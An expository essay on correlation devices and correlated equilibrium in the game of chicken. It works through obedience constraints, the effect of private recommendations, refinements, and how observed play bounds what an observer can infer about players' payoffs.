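# Correlation devices and inferring preferences from correlated play

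## Chicken, utility and the problem of inferring preferences from play

A correlation device randomly draws a combination of actions, one for each person in an interaction, and privately recommends to each person their own action. A traffic light is close to one, since it shows red to one stream of cars and green to the other, so that drivers who have never met avoid hitting each other. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, trace the idea to a 1974 article by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Researchers usually ask what such devices allow people to achieve. One can also ask how much an observer who sees what people do, and perhaps the signals they act on, can work out about what they want.

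### The game

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In chicken, two drivers head for the same crossing, and each chooses whether to yield (Y) or dare (D) without seeing the other's choice.

| | Column yields (Y) | Column dares (D) |
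|---|---|---|
| **Row yields (Y)** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares (D)** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second. A driver does best by daring against someone who yields, slightly less well if both yield, and a good deal worse by yielding to someone who dares. If both dare, they crash. Aumann (1987) used the same numbers in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, and the same four pairs of payoffs are the corner cells of a three-action game that Forges and Ray reproduce from the 1974 article. Researchers still use the game as a test case. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) test their methods on a version of it and then on simulated cars that either wait or go at an uncontrolled junction.

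### What the numbers mean

The payoffs are utilities, which describe a driver's preferences rather than a stock of pleasure that the driver tries to build up. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the consequence of a combination of actions may be a sum of money, a victory or a feeling of guilt, and the payoff records only how the player evaluates it. If a driver would feel ashamed to yield, the 2 already includes the shame. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on individual choice, illustrates utility with a person who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones higher up. Any numbers that rise with the rows will serve as her utilities.

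Any numbers in the right order will do, that is, so long as she knows what each choice will bring. A driver in chicken does not know this. To yield is to take a gamble between 6 and 2, and to dare is to take a gamble between 7 and 0, with odds that depend on the other driver. Game theorists therefore ask more of the numbers. They assume that a player ranks gambles by expected utility, the sum of the payoffs with each one weighted by its probability. The size of the gaps between payoffs now matters, and it has a meaning in terms of choice. Fix the crash at 0 and the win at 7. To write 6 for mutual yielding is then to suppose that the driver would be indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with six chances in seven of winning and one in seven of crashing. (Real drivers are, one hopes, less relaxed about collisions. The small numbers keep the arithmetic easy.)

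The zero and the unit of each driver's scale remain arbitrary. If we multiply all of Row's payoffs by ten and add three to each, Row still ranks every gamble the same way. Because each driver's scale is set separately, a payoff of 7 for both does not show that they want to win equally badly.

### Best replies

An action is a best reply if no other action gives the player a higher payoff, given what the other player does. Daring gives a payoff of 7 against a driver who yields, while yielding gives 6. If the other driver dares, yielding gives 2 and daring gives 0. So each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, and neither action is always best.

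Two differences between payoffs contain everything that matters to this choice. Write u(D,Y) for a player's payoff from daring when the other yields, with the player's own action first. Then

- g = u(D,Y) − u(Y,Y) = 7 − 6 = 1, the gain from daring against a player who yields;
- h = u(Y,D) − u(D,D) = 2 − 0 = 2, the gain from yielding to a player who dares;
- r = g/h = 1/2.

Both g and h are positive in any game of chicken. If h were negative while g stayed positive, a driver would do better to dare whatever the other did, and the game would no longer be chicken. A change of scale changes g and h but not r. After the multiplication by ten above, g is 10, h is 20, and r is still 1/2.

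Let q be the probability that the other driver yields. Yielding has an expected payoff of 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q, and daring has an expected payoff of 7q. Yielding is therefore at least as good when 2 + 4q ≥ 7q, or q ≤ 2/3. In terms of the two differences, g and h, the expected gain from daring is gq and the expected loss is h(1 − q). These are equal when q = h/(g + h) = 1/(1 + r). Daring has the higher expected payoff for a driver who thinks q is above this value.

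### Nash equilibrium

The standard answer to what each driver should expect of the other comes from Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). Nash assumed that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. He defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy maximises that player's payoff given the others' strategies. A strategy may be pure, meaning a definite action, or mixed, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

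Chicken has three Nash equilibria, two of them in pure strategies. In one, Row dares and Column yields. Row would drop from 7 to 6 by yielding and Column would drop from 2 to 0 by daring, so neither has a reason to change. The other is the same with the roles reversed. If both yield, either driver could gain 1 by daring, and if both dare and crash, either could gain 2 by yielding, so neither of these outcomes is an equilibrium.

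The third equilibrium is mixed. Nash showed that an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to actions that are optimal against the others' strategies, so a driver who sometimes yields and sometimes dares must expect the same payoff from both. If Column yields with probability q, Row expects 2 + 4q from yielding and 7q from daring. In equilibrium these are equal, so q = 2/3, and by symmetry Row also yields with probability 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, which is less than the 6 each would get if both yielded.

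Row's payoffs determine the probability with which *Column* yields in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose Row comes to enjoy winning more, so that u(D,Y) rises from 7 to 8 and Row's g from 1 to 2. In the new equilibrium Column yields only half the time, while Row still yields two times in three. Aumann points out the underlying difficulty that in equilibrium a player randomises only to keep the others from deviating, and has no need to do so on his own account. An observer who believes that two drivers are playing the mixed equilibrium should infer each driver's preferences from the other's frequencies.

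The calculation also shows why the order of the payoffs was not enough. If both 7s in the table are replaced by 100, each driver still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, but g becomes 94 and the equilibrium probability of yielding falls from 2/3 to 1/48.

### Separate frequencies and joint distributions

When the drivers mix independently, each yields with probability 2/3, so both yield with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both dare with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Many other joint patterns of play also have each driver yielding two times in three. The table compares independent mixing with one such pattern, in which the drivers never crash.

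| Row's action, Column's action | Independent mixing | No crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Y, Y | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Y, D | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| D, Y | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| D, D | 1/9 | 0 |
| How often each driver yields | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Expected payoff to each driver | 14/3 | 5 |

The joint distribution of play lists the probability of each combination of actions. It determines how often each driver yields, but different joint distributions can give the same frequencies. Suppose each driver yields two times in three and they crash with probability x. Then each outcome in which only one driver yields has probability 1/3 − x, and both yield with probability 1/3 + x. Any x from 0 to 1/3 is possible, and x = 1/9 if the drivers choose independently. Each driver's expected payoff is 5 − 3x, so it falls from 5 to 4 as x rises from 0 to 1/3, even though each driver yields just as often.

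The drivers can get any other value only if their choices depend on related observations. Aumann describes both mixed and correlated strategies as choosing after observing a random event. The observations are independent for mixed strategies, as if each player spun a private roulette wheel, but can be related for correlated strategies. In the simplest correlated case, everyone watches the same coin. An observer therefore needs to record the drivers' choices as pairs. If the records show only that Row and Column each yielded on 200 of 300 days, there could have been no crashes or 100.

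### From play back to preferences

Inverse game theory infers payoffs from observed behaviour, the reverse of the reasoning so far. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines an inverse game as a game without its payoff functions, together with the observed strategies, and the usual solution as a set of payoffs that would make those strategies a Nash equilibrium. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues replace the strategies with a list of joint actions and allow for other kinds of equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, say the inferred payoffs can be used to predict behaviour, analyse hypothetical changes, and design rules for people to interact under. For example, a traffic engineer who knows only how drivers behave at the present junction cannot say how they would behave at a redesigned one, but knowing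 what they want would help.

Someone choosing alone who takes an apple when a banana is also on offer presumably prefers the apple, although, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out, a person may prefer one thing and choose another because of a false belief about what is available. In a game, beliefs matter much more, because a player's choice depends on what she expects the others to do. A driver stops at a red light because she expects the cross traffic to go and prefers a delay to a collision. If she is quite sure of the cross traffic, we can infer from her stopping that h is positive, but we learn nothing about g, which concerns what she would do if the other cars held back. If she stops at a red light at three in the morning with no car in sight, she must have another reason, perhaps fear of cameras or respect for the law. That reason belongs in her payoffs, so the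 table above does not describe her game.

When a driver is uncertain what the other will do, an observer who sees her yield cannot tell how she values winning relative to crashing without knowing her expectations. If she yields while expecting the other to yield with probability q, then gq ≤ h(1 − q), so r ≤ (1 − q)/q. If q is 1/2, r is at most 1. If q is 9/10, r is at most 1/9, so she must dislike a crash far more than she enjoys winning. If q is 1/10, r can be as high as 9.

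Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues, chiefly against the economist Ken Binmore, that defining payoffs through choices cannot avoid this problem. Players choose strategies, and the outcome also depends on other people's strategies, so no player can choose among all the outcomes. In Lehtinen's example, a first player goes left or right, and a second player then picks the outcome. On the left, the second player chooses between A, worth 2 to the first player, and D, worth 0. On the right, the choice is between B, worth 3 to the first player, and C, worth 0. The second player prefers A to D and C to B. The first player foresees this and goes left, which leads to A. An observer who inferred from this move that the first player prefers A to B would be wrong, because B is worth more to that player. Lehtinen also borrows a case from the philosopher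 Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy would much rather hear yes than no, but none of his choices could reveal that preference, because Elizabeth decides the answer.

Binmore asks what a player would do if they knew the other's action in advance. In chicken, a player would dare against a driver who yields and yield to one who dares. Lehtinen accepts this as an account of what payoffs mean, but objects that nobody in the game faces such a choice, so the method cannot be used to find the payoffs. One may add that in chicken, choices made with full knowledge of the other's action would reveal only that g and h are positive. They would not reveal r, which determines what a driver does when in doubt about the other's action.

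Despite these problems, Lehtinen allows that experiments with games can yield reasonably reliable information about preferences, provided the experimenter assumes that the players reason as some theory of equilibrium supposes. The same data cannot then also test that theory. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues more broadly that economists were wrong to try to do without unobservable states of mind. For the driver who yields, the relevant state of mind is q, her belief about whether the other driver will yield. An observer who knows q can use her action to put a bound on r. A correlation device is useful to the observer because its known probabilities can supply q. If the drivers trust the device and expect each other to follow it, each recommendation implies a probability that the other driver will yield.

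## Correlated equilibrium and the role of private recommendations

Suppose a mediator puts three cards in a hat, marked YY, YD and DY. She draws one at random and whispers the first letter to Row and the second to Column. Both drivers know which cards are in the hat, but neither hears the other's letter. If each driver follows the letter they hear, the result is the crash-free pattern in the table above. We can now check whether each would want to follow it.

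A driver who hears D knows that the other driver heard Y, because only one card has a D in her place and its other letter is Y. If he follows his recommendation, daring gives her 7 and yielding gives her 6. If she hears Y, the other driver is equally likely to have heard Y or D, so the probability q that he yields is 1/2 if he follows his recommendation. Yielding then gives her 2 + 4 × 1/2 = 4, and daring gives her 7 × 1/2 = 3.5. Each driver therefore does best to follow either recommendation if she expects the other to follow his. She hears D one time in three and Y two times in three, so her expected payoff is 7 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 5.

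Independent play cannot give both drivers this much. Their payoffs total 10 with the device, compared with 9 in either pure equilibrium and 28/3, or about 9.33, in the mixed one. Even a lottery over the three Nash equilibria therefore could not give them 5 each.

Aumann's 1974 article used a device of this kind in the three-action game that Forges and Ray reproduce. The third action stops (7, 2) and (2, 7) from being equilibria, because the player who gets 2 could switch to it and get 3. No Nash equilibrium of the larger game gives either player more than 14/3. The device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Row learns only whether it picked A, and Column learns only whether it picked C. If Row dares after A, Column dares after C, and each yields otherwise, then A leads to DY, B to YY and C to YD. Each player again expects 5, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

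### The obedience constraints

Formally, a correlation device is a probability distribution p over joint actions. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative action bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i, and the sum runs over all combinations of those actions. The bracket is what player i gains by following the recommendation instead of switching to bᵢ. These inequalities are called the obedience constraints.

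The weights in the sum are joint probabilities, although a player who has heard a recommendation will use conditional ones. Aumann shows that the choice makes no difference. Dividing the sum by the total probability of the recommendation aᵢ gives the expected gain from following it, given that the player has heard it, and dividing by a positive number does not change the sign. If the mediator never recommends aᵢ, every term is zero and the constraint holds trivially.

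In chicken each driver can hear two recommendations and has one alternative to each, so there are four constraints. Write p(YD) for the probability that Row hears Y and Column hears D, and so on. In terms of g and h, they are:

- Row hears Y: h × p(YD) ≥ g × p(YY)
- Row hears D: g × p(DY) ≥ h × p(DD)
- Column hears Y: h × p(DY) ≥ g × p(YY)
- Column hears D: g × p(YD) ≥ h × p(DD)

With g = 1 and h = 2, YD and DY must each be at least half as likely as YY and at least twice as likely as DD. A driver who hears Y gains by daring if the other driver also heard Y, but loses if he heard D. If the hat contains too many YY cards, the risk of that loss is too small to deter her from daring.

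In some games, a correlation device cannot help the players. In a prisoner's dilemma that Aumann gives, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0. If they tossed a coin to decide which one defects, each would expect 3, more than from mutual cooperation. But each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Every bracket in the sum is therefore negative for a player asked to cooperate, so no device that ever recommends cooperating can satisfy the constraint.

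### What privacy does

Suppose the mediator reads the whole card aloud. After YD or DY, the drivers still do best to follow the recommendations. But after YY, each knows that the other is about to yield, so each could gain 1 by daring. When the recommendations were private, a driver told to yield did so only because the other might have been told to dare.

Once both drivers have the same information, their actions must form a Nash equilibrium of chicken, or one of them would want to change. Public announcements can therefore produce only lotteries over Nash equilibria. The simplest is a fair coin that decides who dares, which is roughly how a traffic light works. Each driver's expected payoff is then (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. Keeping the instructions private would change nothing here, because each driver can infer the other's instruction from her own. The coin prevents every crash, but its expected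 payoff is lower than the mixed equilibrium's 14/3. Drivers who mix independently both yield four times in nine, and with these payoffs that outweighs the occasional collision.

The outcome also depends on who can see which recommendations. Suppose that Row alone can see the whole card and that Column knows this. Row now dares after YY, when the mediator has asked both to yield. When Column hears Y, Column expects Row to dare whichever card it is, and so does best to yield. Row's expected payoff rises from 5 to 16/3, while Column's falls to 11/3.

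The constraints don't require an actual mediator. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, shows that the players of chicken can reach every correlated equilibrium by talking publicly before the game, given suitable limits on the messages they can produce and understand and on what they know about each other's limits. Aumann derives the same constraints by assuming that players are rational and have a common prior. Learning processes can also generate correlated play.

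### The full set of correlated equilibria

The three-card device is one of infinitely many that satisfy the constraints in chicken. Each device has four probabilities that sum to one, so only three are free, and we can picture the set of devices as a three-dimensional solid. The solid has five corners, and its faces are flat because each constraint is linear in the probabilities.

| YY | YD | DY | DD | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
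|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 14/3 | 14/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The top three rows are the Nash equilibria. According to Calvó-Armengol's *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, two-player games with two actions each and no dominant action have either a single correlated equilibrium or a set of them with exactly five corners. *On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) describes the five-cornered set as a bipyramid over a triangle, which is two triangular pyramids joined at the base. In our game, the three Nash equilibria are the corners of the shared base. This base contains everything that public lotteries can achieve, and private recommendations add a pyramid on each side. The tips of the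 two pyramids are the devices with payoffs of 5.25 and 3.6.

The set of correlated equilibria is convex, meaning that any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another. Suppose the mediator secretly tosses a coin to decide which of two devices to run. Under each device, a player who switches from aᵢ to bᵢ gains nothing on average, so she gains nothing from switching under the mixture either. The set of Nash equilibria need not be convex. In chicken, the average of the two pure equilibria is the fair coin, which no pair of independent strategies can reproduce.

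The constraints and payoffs are both linear in the probabilities, so we can find the best device by linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The drivers' combined payoff is 12p(YY) + 9p(YD) + 9p(DY). Its maximum always occurs at a corner, so we need only compare the totals at the five corners, the largest of which is 10.5. In bigger games a computer solves the same kind of problem with more variables. Draisma and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class that includes many searches for fixed points, and that finding a second one is NP-complete.

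In *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017) analyze this same game for devices that treat the drivers alike. Their payoff formula rearranges to 4.5 + 1.5p(YY) − 4.5p(DD), where 4.5 is the payoff from the fair coin. Moving probability from the coin's outcomes to mutual yielding raises the payoff, and moving the same amount to crashes lowers it three times as much.

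At the best corner, a driver who hears Y believes that the other will yield with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. At that probability, yielding and daring have the same expected payoff, 14/3, so she would dare if mutual yielding were any more likely.

Correlation can also do harm, as it does at the corner where each driver expects 3.6. A driver who hears Y there knows that the other has heard D, and yields to avoid a crash. A driver who hears D believes that the other has heard Y with probability (2/5)/(3/5) = 2/3, so she too expects 14/3 from either action and has no reason to disobey. The drivers crash one time in five and never both yield. Each would be better off with the coin, or with no device and the mixed equilibrium, but neither can improve her payoff by changing her own behaviour alone.

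These corners depend on the payoffs only through r. If both drivers have the same r, the last three rows of the table are proportional to (1, r, r, r²), (1, r, r, 0) and (0, 1, 1, r). Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022), in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, compute the corners for a harsher junction, where a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0 and each driver gets −99 in a crash. There g = 1 and h = 99, so r = 1/99. The device that most often has both drivers stop puts probability 99/101 on that outcome and 1/101 on each outcome in which only one goes, in proportion to (1, r, r, 0).

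That device gives each driver an expected payoff of only 1/101, while a fair coin would give each 1/2. In our game, by contrast, the drivers' payoffs total 12 if both yield and only 9 if one dares and the other yields. Kar, Ray and Serrano (2005), in *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions*, show that comparing these two totals determines which device maximizes the drivers' combined payoff in any game of chicken. If mutual yielding has the higher total, the best device puts as much weight on YY as the constraints permit. Otherwise, a lottery over the two pure equilibria does at least as well as any other device. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) chose payoffs for which a public and a private device do equally well, and found that people still followed them at different rates.

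### From signals to recommendations

Aumann's A, B and C were signals rather than recommendations. A signal could be a letter, a colour or the weather in another city, and it might give a player much more information than she needs to choose an action. We still lose no patterns of play by considering only devices that recommend actions.

Suppose that each player has a rule for turning a device's signals into actions, and that no player can gain by changing her rule alone. A mediator can run the device in private, apply the players' rules herself and tell each player only the resulting action. A player who is told Y learns that her signal was one of those after which she would have yielded. Yielding was a best reply to each of those signals, so it is still a best reply when she does not know which one occurred. The new device therefore satisfies the obedience constraints and produces the same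 joint distribution of play. The converse holds because a recommendation is itself a kind of signal. Aumann proves the equivalence in this way, and Forges and Ray note that it is a special case of the revelation principle, which allows theorists to replace complicated arrangements with ones in which people report what they know and follow the mediator's recommendations.

The replacement keeps the pattern of play but can change what players believe when they act, a point Forges and Ray credit to Bach and Perea. In chicken, suppose the mediator uses the three cards on half of all days and the fair coin on the other half, and tells the drivers which one she is using. A driver who hears Y on a card day thinks the other will yield with probability 1/2. A driver who hears Y on a coin day is sure the other will dare. If the mediator stops announcing the type of day, p(YY) is 1/6 and p(YD) is 5/12,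 so a driver who hears Y now thinks the other will yield with probability 2/7. The drivers behave as before, but neither ever held that belief in the original arrangement. An observer who wants to use q to interpret a driver's choice needs to know which signals the driver actually received.

### Commitment and enforcement

So far, each player hears a recommendation and then decides whether to follow it. A joint distribution satisfies the weaker condition of coarse correlated equilibrium if every player would commit to following her recommendation before hearing it, assuming that the others also commit. A player who refuses must choose an action without any signal.

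Forges and Ray illustrate it with a game from Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives each player a payoff of 3. A device that puts probability 1/3 on each of the three diagonal outcomes gives each player an expected payoff of (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 if both accept it. If the row player refuses while the column player accepts, the column player's three actions are equally likely, and the row player can expect at most 8/3. Both players therefore accept. But if the row player could reconsider after hearing Bottom, he would realise that the column player was going to play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2. The players need the commitment because each will sometimes regret having accepted.

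In chicken, and in any game where each player has only two actions, the coarse and ordinary conditions are equivalent. A driver who refuses the device and always dares departs from its recommendations only when it would have recommended yielding. Comparing accepting the device with always daring is therefore the same as comparing yielding with daring after a Y. Researchers cannot use an experiment on chicken to distinguish the two kinds of equilibrium, but in larger games they can differ a lot. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that researchers often say programs that learn by playing each other have reached correlated equilibria when the programs have reached only coarse ones.

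A mediator who can force players to follow her instructions does not need to satisfy any of these constraints. She could order both drivers to yield every time, giving each a payoff of 6. In practice, mediators usually enforce instructions by penalizing disobedience, which changes the game's payoffs. Suppose the police fine a driver who dares after being told to yield, and the fine lowers her payoff by 1.5. Daring against a driver who yields now gives her 5.5 rather than 7. This is less than the 6 she gets by yielding, so she yields even when she knows the other driver has been told to yield.

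### What it means to trust a device

The calculation supporting the three-card device assumed that the drivers trust it, meaning that they know the distribution, believe that the mediator draws honestly from it and passes on the right letters, and expect each other to follow the recommendations. Drivers can lack any one of these beliefs while holding the others.

The players might have different ideas about the distribution. Suppose they agree that Row will dare if one horse wins a race and Column will dare if the other does. If each is almost certain that her own horse will win, each expects a payoff close to 7. Both will abide by the result, though at most one of them can get 7. Aumann calls an arrangement like this a subjective correlated equilibrium. He points out that any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that never do better than some alternative and sometimes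 do worse) has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is as close as we like to the highest she could get in the game. The theory therefore rules out very little when players can disagree about the odds. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) avoided this problem in their experiments with chicken by publicly announcing the distribution from which they drew private recommendations.

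A mediator may announce one distribution and draw from another. Suppose Row suspects that eight cards in ten are really marked YY, with one each of YD and DY. When she hears Y, she thinks the other driver will yield with probability 8/9. Her expected payoff is then about 6.2 from daring and 5.6 from yielding, so she dares. She would dare even if her suspicion were wrong, because her choice depends on the distribution she believes in.

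Even if the mediator is honest and the arithmetic is correct, the drivers may not expect each other to follow the recommendations. If both ignore the mediator and play the mixed equilibrium, neither has a reason to start listening. With the fair coin, it would be just as good an equilibrium for each driver to do the opposite of what she hears. Kar and colleagues cite an example by Ray in which everyone does better in an equilibrium of disobedience than by obeying. The same happens in chicken if both drivers reverse the recommendations of the device that gives each an expected payoff of 3.6. A driver who hears Y knows that the other has heard D and will yield, so she dares and gets 7. A driver who hears D expects 10/3 from yielding and only 7/3 from daring, so she yields. Reversing the recommendations is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.8.

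Kar and colleagues argue that multiple equilibria make it hard to bring about one particular correlated equilibrium. They consider devices that put positive probability on every outcome except the crash, in games where mutual yielding has the highest total payoff. They prove that a designer who does not know the payoffs cannot write a single set of rules that, in every such game, has the intended distribution as its only Nash equilibrium outcome. In theory, then, following the device's recommendations is a best reply if others follow them, but the drivers' expectation that others will do so must come from outside the theory, such as from habit or past experience with the device.

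### When the device makes mistakes

Even a mediator everyone trusts might occasionally select the wrong combination of recommendations. Kline, Huang and Man (2026), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, ask which correlated equilibria could survive such mistakes. The ordinary definition does not determine what players believe about combinations that have probability zero, although a tiny chance of such a combination may change what they do.

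The definition of correlated perfect equilibrium adds small errors to the mediator's distribution. A correlated equilibrium is perfect in this sense if some sequence of distributions converges to it and meets two conditions. Every distribution in the sequence must give positive probability to every joint action, and each action that the original device sometimes recommends must remain a best reply under every distribution in the sequence. All the players form their beliefs from the same perturbed distribution. Kline and colleagues prove that every finite game has a correlated perfect equilibrium, and that such an equilibrium never recommends a weakly dominated action.

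An example from Dhillon and Mertens shows what the test can exclude. Each of two players can stay out or enter by choosing y or z. If either stays out, both get 0. If both enter and their choices match, the first player gets 1 and the second loses 2; when they differ, these payoffs are reversed. A device always tells exactly one player to enter and the other to stay out, with all four ways of doing so equally likely. A player told to enter knows that the other will stay out, so she gets 0 whatever she does and has no reason to deviate. A player told to stay out would expect to lose 1/2 by entering. Following the recommendations is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

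If there is any chance, however small, that the mediator mistakenly tells both players to enter, at least one player must expect a loss after some recommendation to enter, because the players lose 1 between them whenever this mistake happens. That player would rather stay out. This is true for every choice of errors, so the device fails the test. A device that always tells the first player to stay out and tells the second to choose y or z with equal probability passes, and so does its mirror image. The failed device is the average of these two, so the set of correlated perfect equilibria need not be convex, unlike the set of correlated equilibria.

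Earlier refinements assume instead that players make mistakes in their actions. Myerson's acceptable correlated equilibrium, from 1986, allows players to make mistakes together but makes mistakes by larger groups much less likely. It excludes no equilibrium in the game of staying out or entering. Dhillon and Mertens (1996) require the players' mistakes to be independent, and when the mediator can only recommend actions, the only equilibrium that survives in this game is for both players always to stay out. The right refinement therefore depends on where we think the mistakes come from.

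In chicken, every correlated equilibrium is perfect in the sense of Kline and colleagues. The device that puts probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 on YY, YD, DY and DD uses every outcome and satisfies all four obedience constraints strictly. If we mix a little of it into any other correlated equilibrium, the constraints still hold, and shrinking its weight to zero gives the sequence that the definition requires.

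This standard is lenient because the theorist may choose the errors, which a mediator usually cannot do. With the device that gives each driver 5.25, a driver who hears Y is indifferent between yielding and daring. If the mediator mistakenly substitutes YY in even one draw in a hundred, a driver who knows this and hears Y will dare. With the three-card device, the mediator could substitute YY in up to a quarter of the draws before a driver who heard Y would prefer to dare. At exactly a quarter, the three-card device becomes the one that gives 5.25, so its margin for error comes with a payoff 0.25 lower for each driver.

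## What following a recommendation reveals about a player's payoffs

Suppose an observer knows which cards are in the hat and sees two drivers follow their recommendations day after day, but does not know their payoffs. Earlier we used known values of g and h to look for probabilities that satisfied the obedience constraints. The observer has the reverse problem of finding g and h from the probabilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) point out in *Inverse Game Theory* that the constraints are linear in either the probabilities or the payoffs if we hold the other fixed, because each term is a probability times a difference in payoffs. Linear programming can therefore find payoffs that explain a correlated equilibrium, just as it can find a correlated equilibrium from payoffs. It can also find payoffs that explain an observed Nash equilibrium, although finding a Nash equilibrium from payoffs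 can be very hard.

### Bounds from obedience

Row's constraints are g × p(YY) ≤ h × p(YD) when she hears Y, and g × p(DY) ≥ h × p(DD) when she hears D. Since h is positive in chicken, we can divide by it and combine the two:

p(DD)/p(DY) ≤ r ≤ p(YD)/p(YY).

The upper bound comes from her yielding when told to yield, and the lower bound from her daring when told to dare. If the device never draws YY, there is no upper bound. Column's bounds are the same with YD and DY exchanged.

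We can also derive the bounds from the driver's beliefs. If she yields, r is at most (1 − q)/q, and if she dares, r is at least that. With the three cards, q is 1/2 for a driver who hears Y, so yielding shows that her r is at most 1. A driver who hears D is sure that the other will yield, so daring shows only that her r is not negative.

The values of r that pass both tests form the identified set. The table gives this set for five patterns of play, all equilibria for drivers whose true r is 1/2. Two of the devices are named after the payoff they give each driver. The last column gives a different estimate, explained below.

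| Pattern of play | YY | YD | DY | DD | Identified set for r | Estimate from yielding frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | exactly 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three cards | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 5.25 device | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3.6 device | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 or more | 3/2 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | any (only g, h ≥ 0) | 1 |

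Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, recommend reporting the whole set and choosing a single member only once its intended use is known. Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016), in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, call such a set sharp if it excludes every game that the observations rule out. The sets in the table are sharp. A driver with r = 0.9 would follow the three-card device as faithfully as one with r = 0.1, so no analysis of that play could tell them apart.

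The fair coin is the device most like a traffic light, and it reveals the least. Each driver can infer the other's instruction from her own, so neither ever has to weigh a possible win against a possible crash. In general, the upper bound on r divided by the lower bound is

p(YD) × p(DY) / [p(YY) × p(DD)].

This ratio is 1 when the drivers choose independently, and it grows as their actions become more negatively correlated. If YY, YD, DY and DD have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is (0.3 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.1) = 3, and r lies between 1/3 and 1. The better a device is at keeping one driver back while the other goes, the less we can learn about the drivers' payoffs from watching them obey it.

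So far we have assumed that the game is chicken, but correlation does help an observer who knows only that each driver has two actions. If the drivers mix independently with the frequencies in the table, their play fits g = 1 and h = 2, but it fits g = −1 and h = −2 just as well. With the negative values, each driver would prefer to match the other's action, and she would still be indifferent when the other yields two times in three. If the drivers' actions are negatively correlated, the two constraints together rule out negative values of g and h. The observer can then tell that the drivers want to avoid doing the same thing, though not how strongly.

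### Why indifference is informative

With independent mixing, a driver always believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, and she sometimes yields and sometimes dares. The observer learns that r is at most 1/2 when she yields and at least 1/2 when she dares. She must therefore be indifferent between the two, which gives the equation r = 1/2, whereas a strict preference would give only an inequality.

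Under the three-card device, she strictly prefers to obey either recommendation. She gets 0.5 more by obeying than by disobeying after Y, and 1 more after D. Her payoffs could therefore change a little without changing what she does, and the observer cannot distinguish between payoffs within that margin.

A driver who hears Y from the 5.25 device is indifferent between yielding and daring, but an observer who sees her yield every time can conclude only that r is at most 1/2, since she would also yield if r were 0.1. (If she sometimes dared after hearing Y, while still trusting the other driver to obey, the observer could conclude that r was exactly 1/2.) A driver who hears D from the 3.6 device also believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, and she dares, so r is at least 1/2. An observer who has seen the same driver obey both devices knows that r = 1/2, because the driver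 has taken both actions while holding the same belief.

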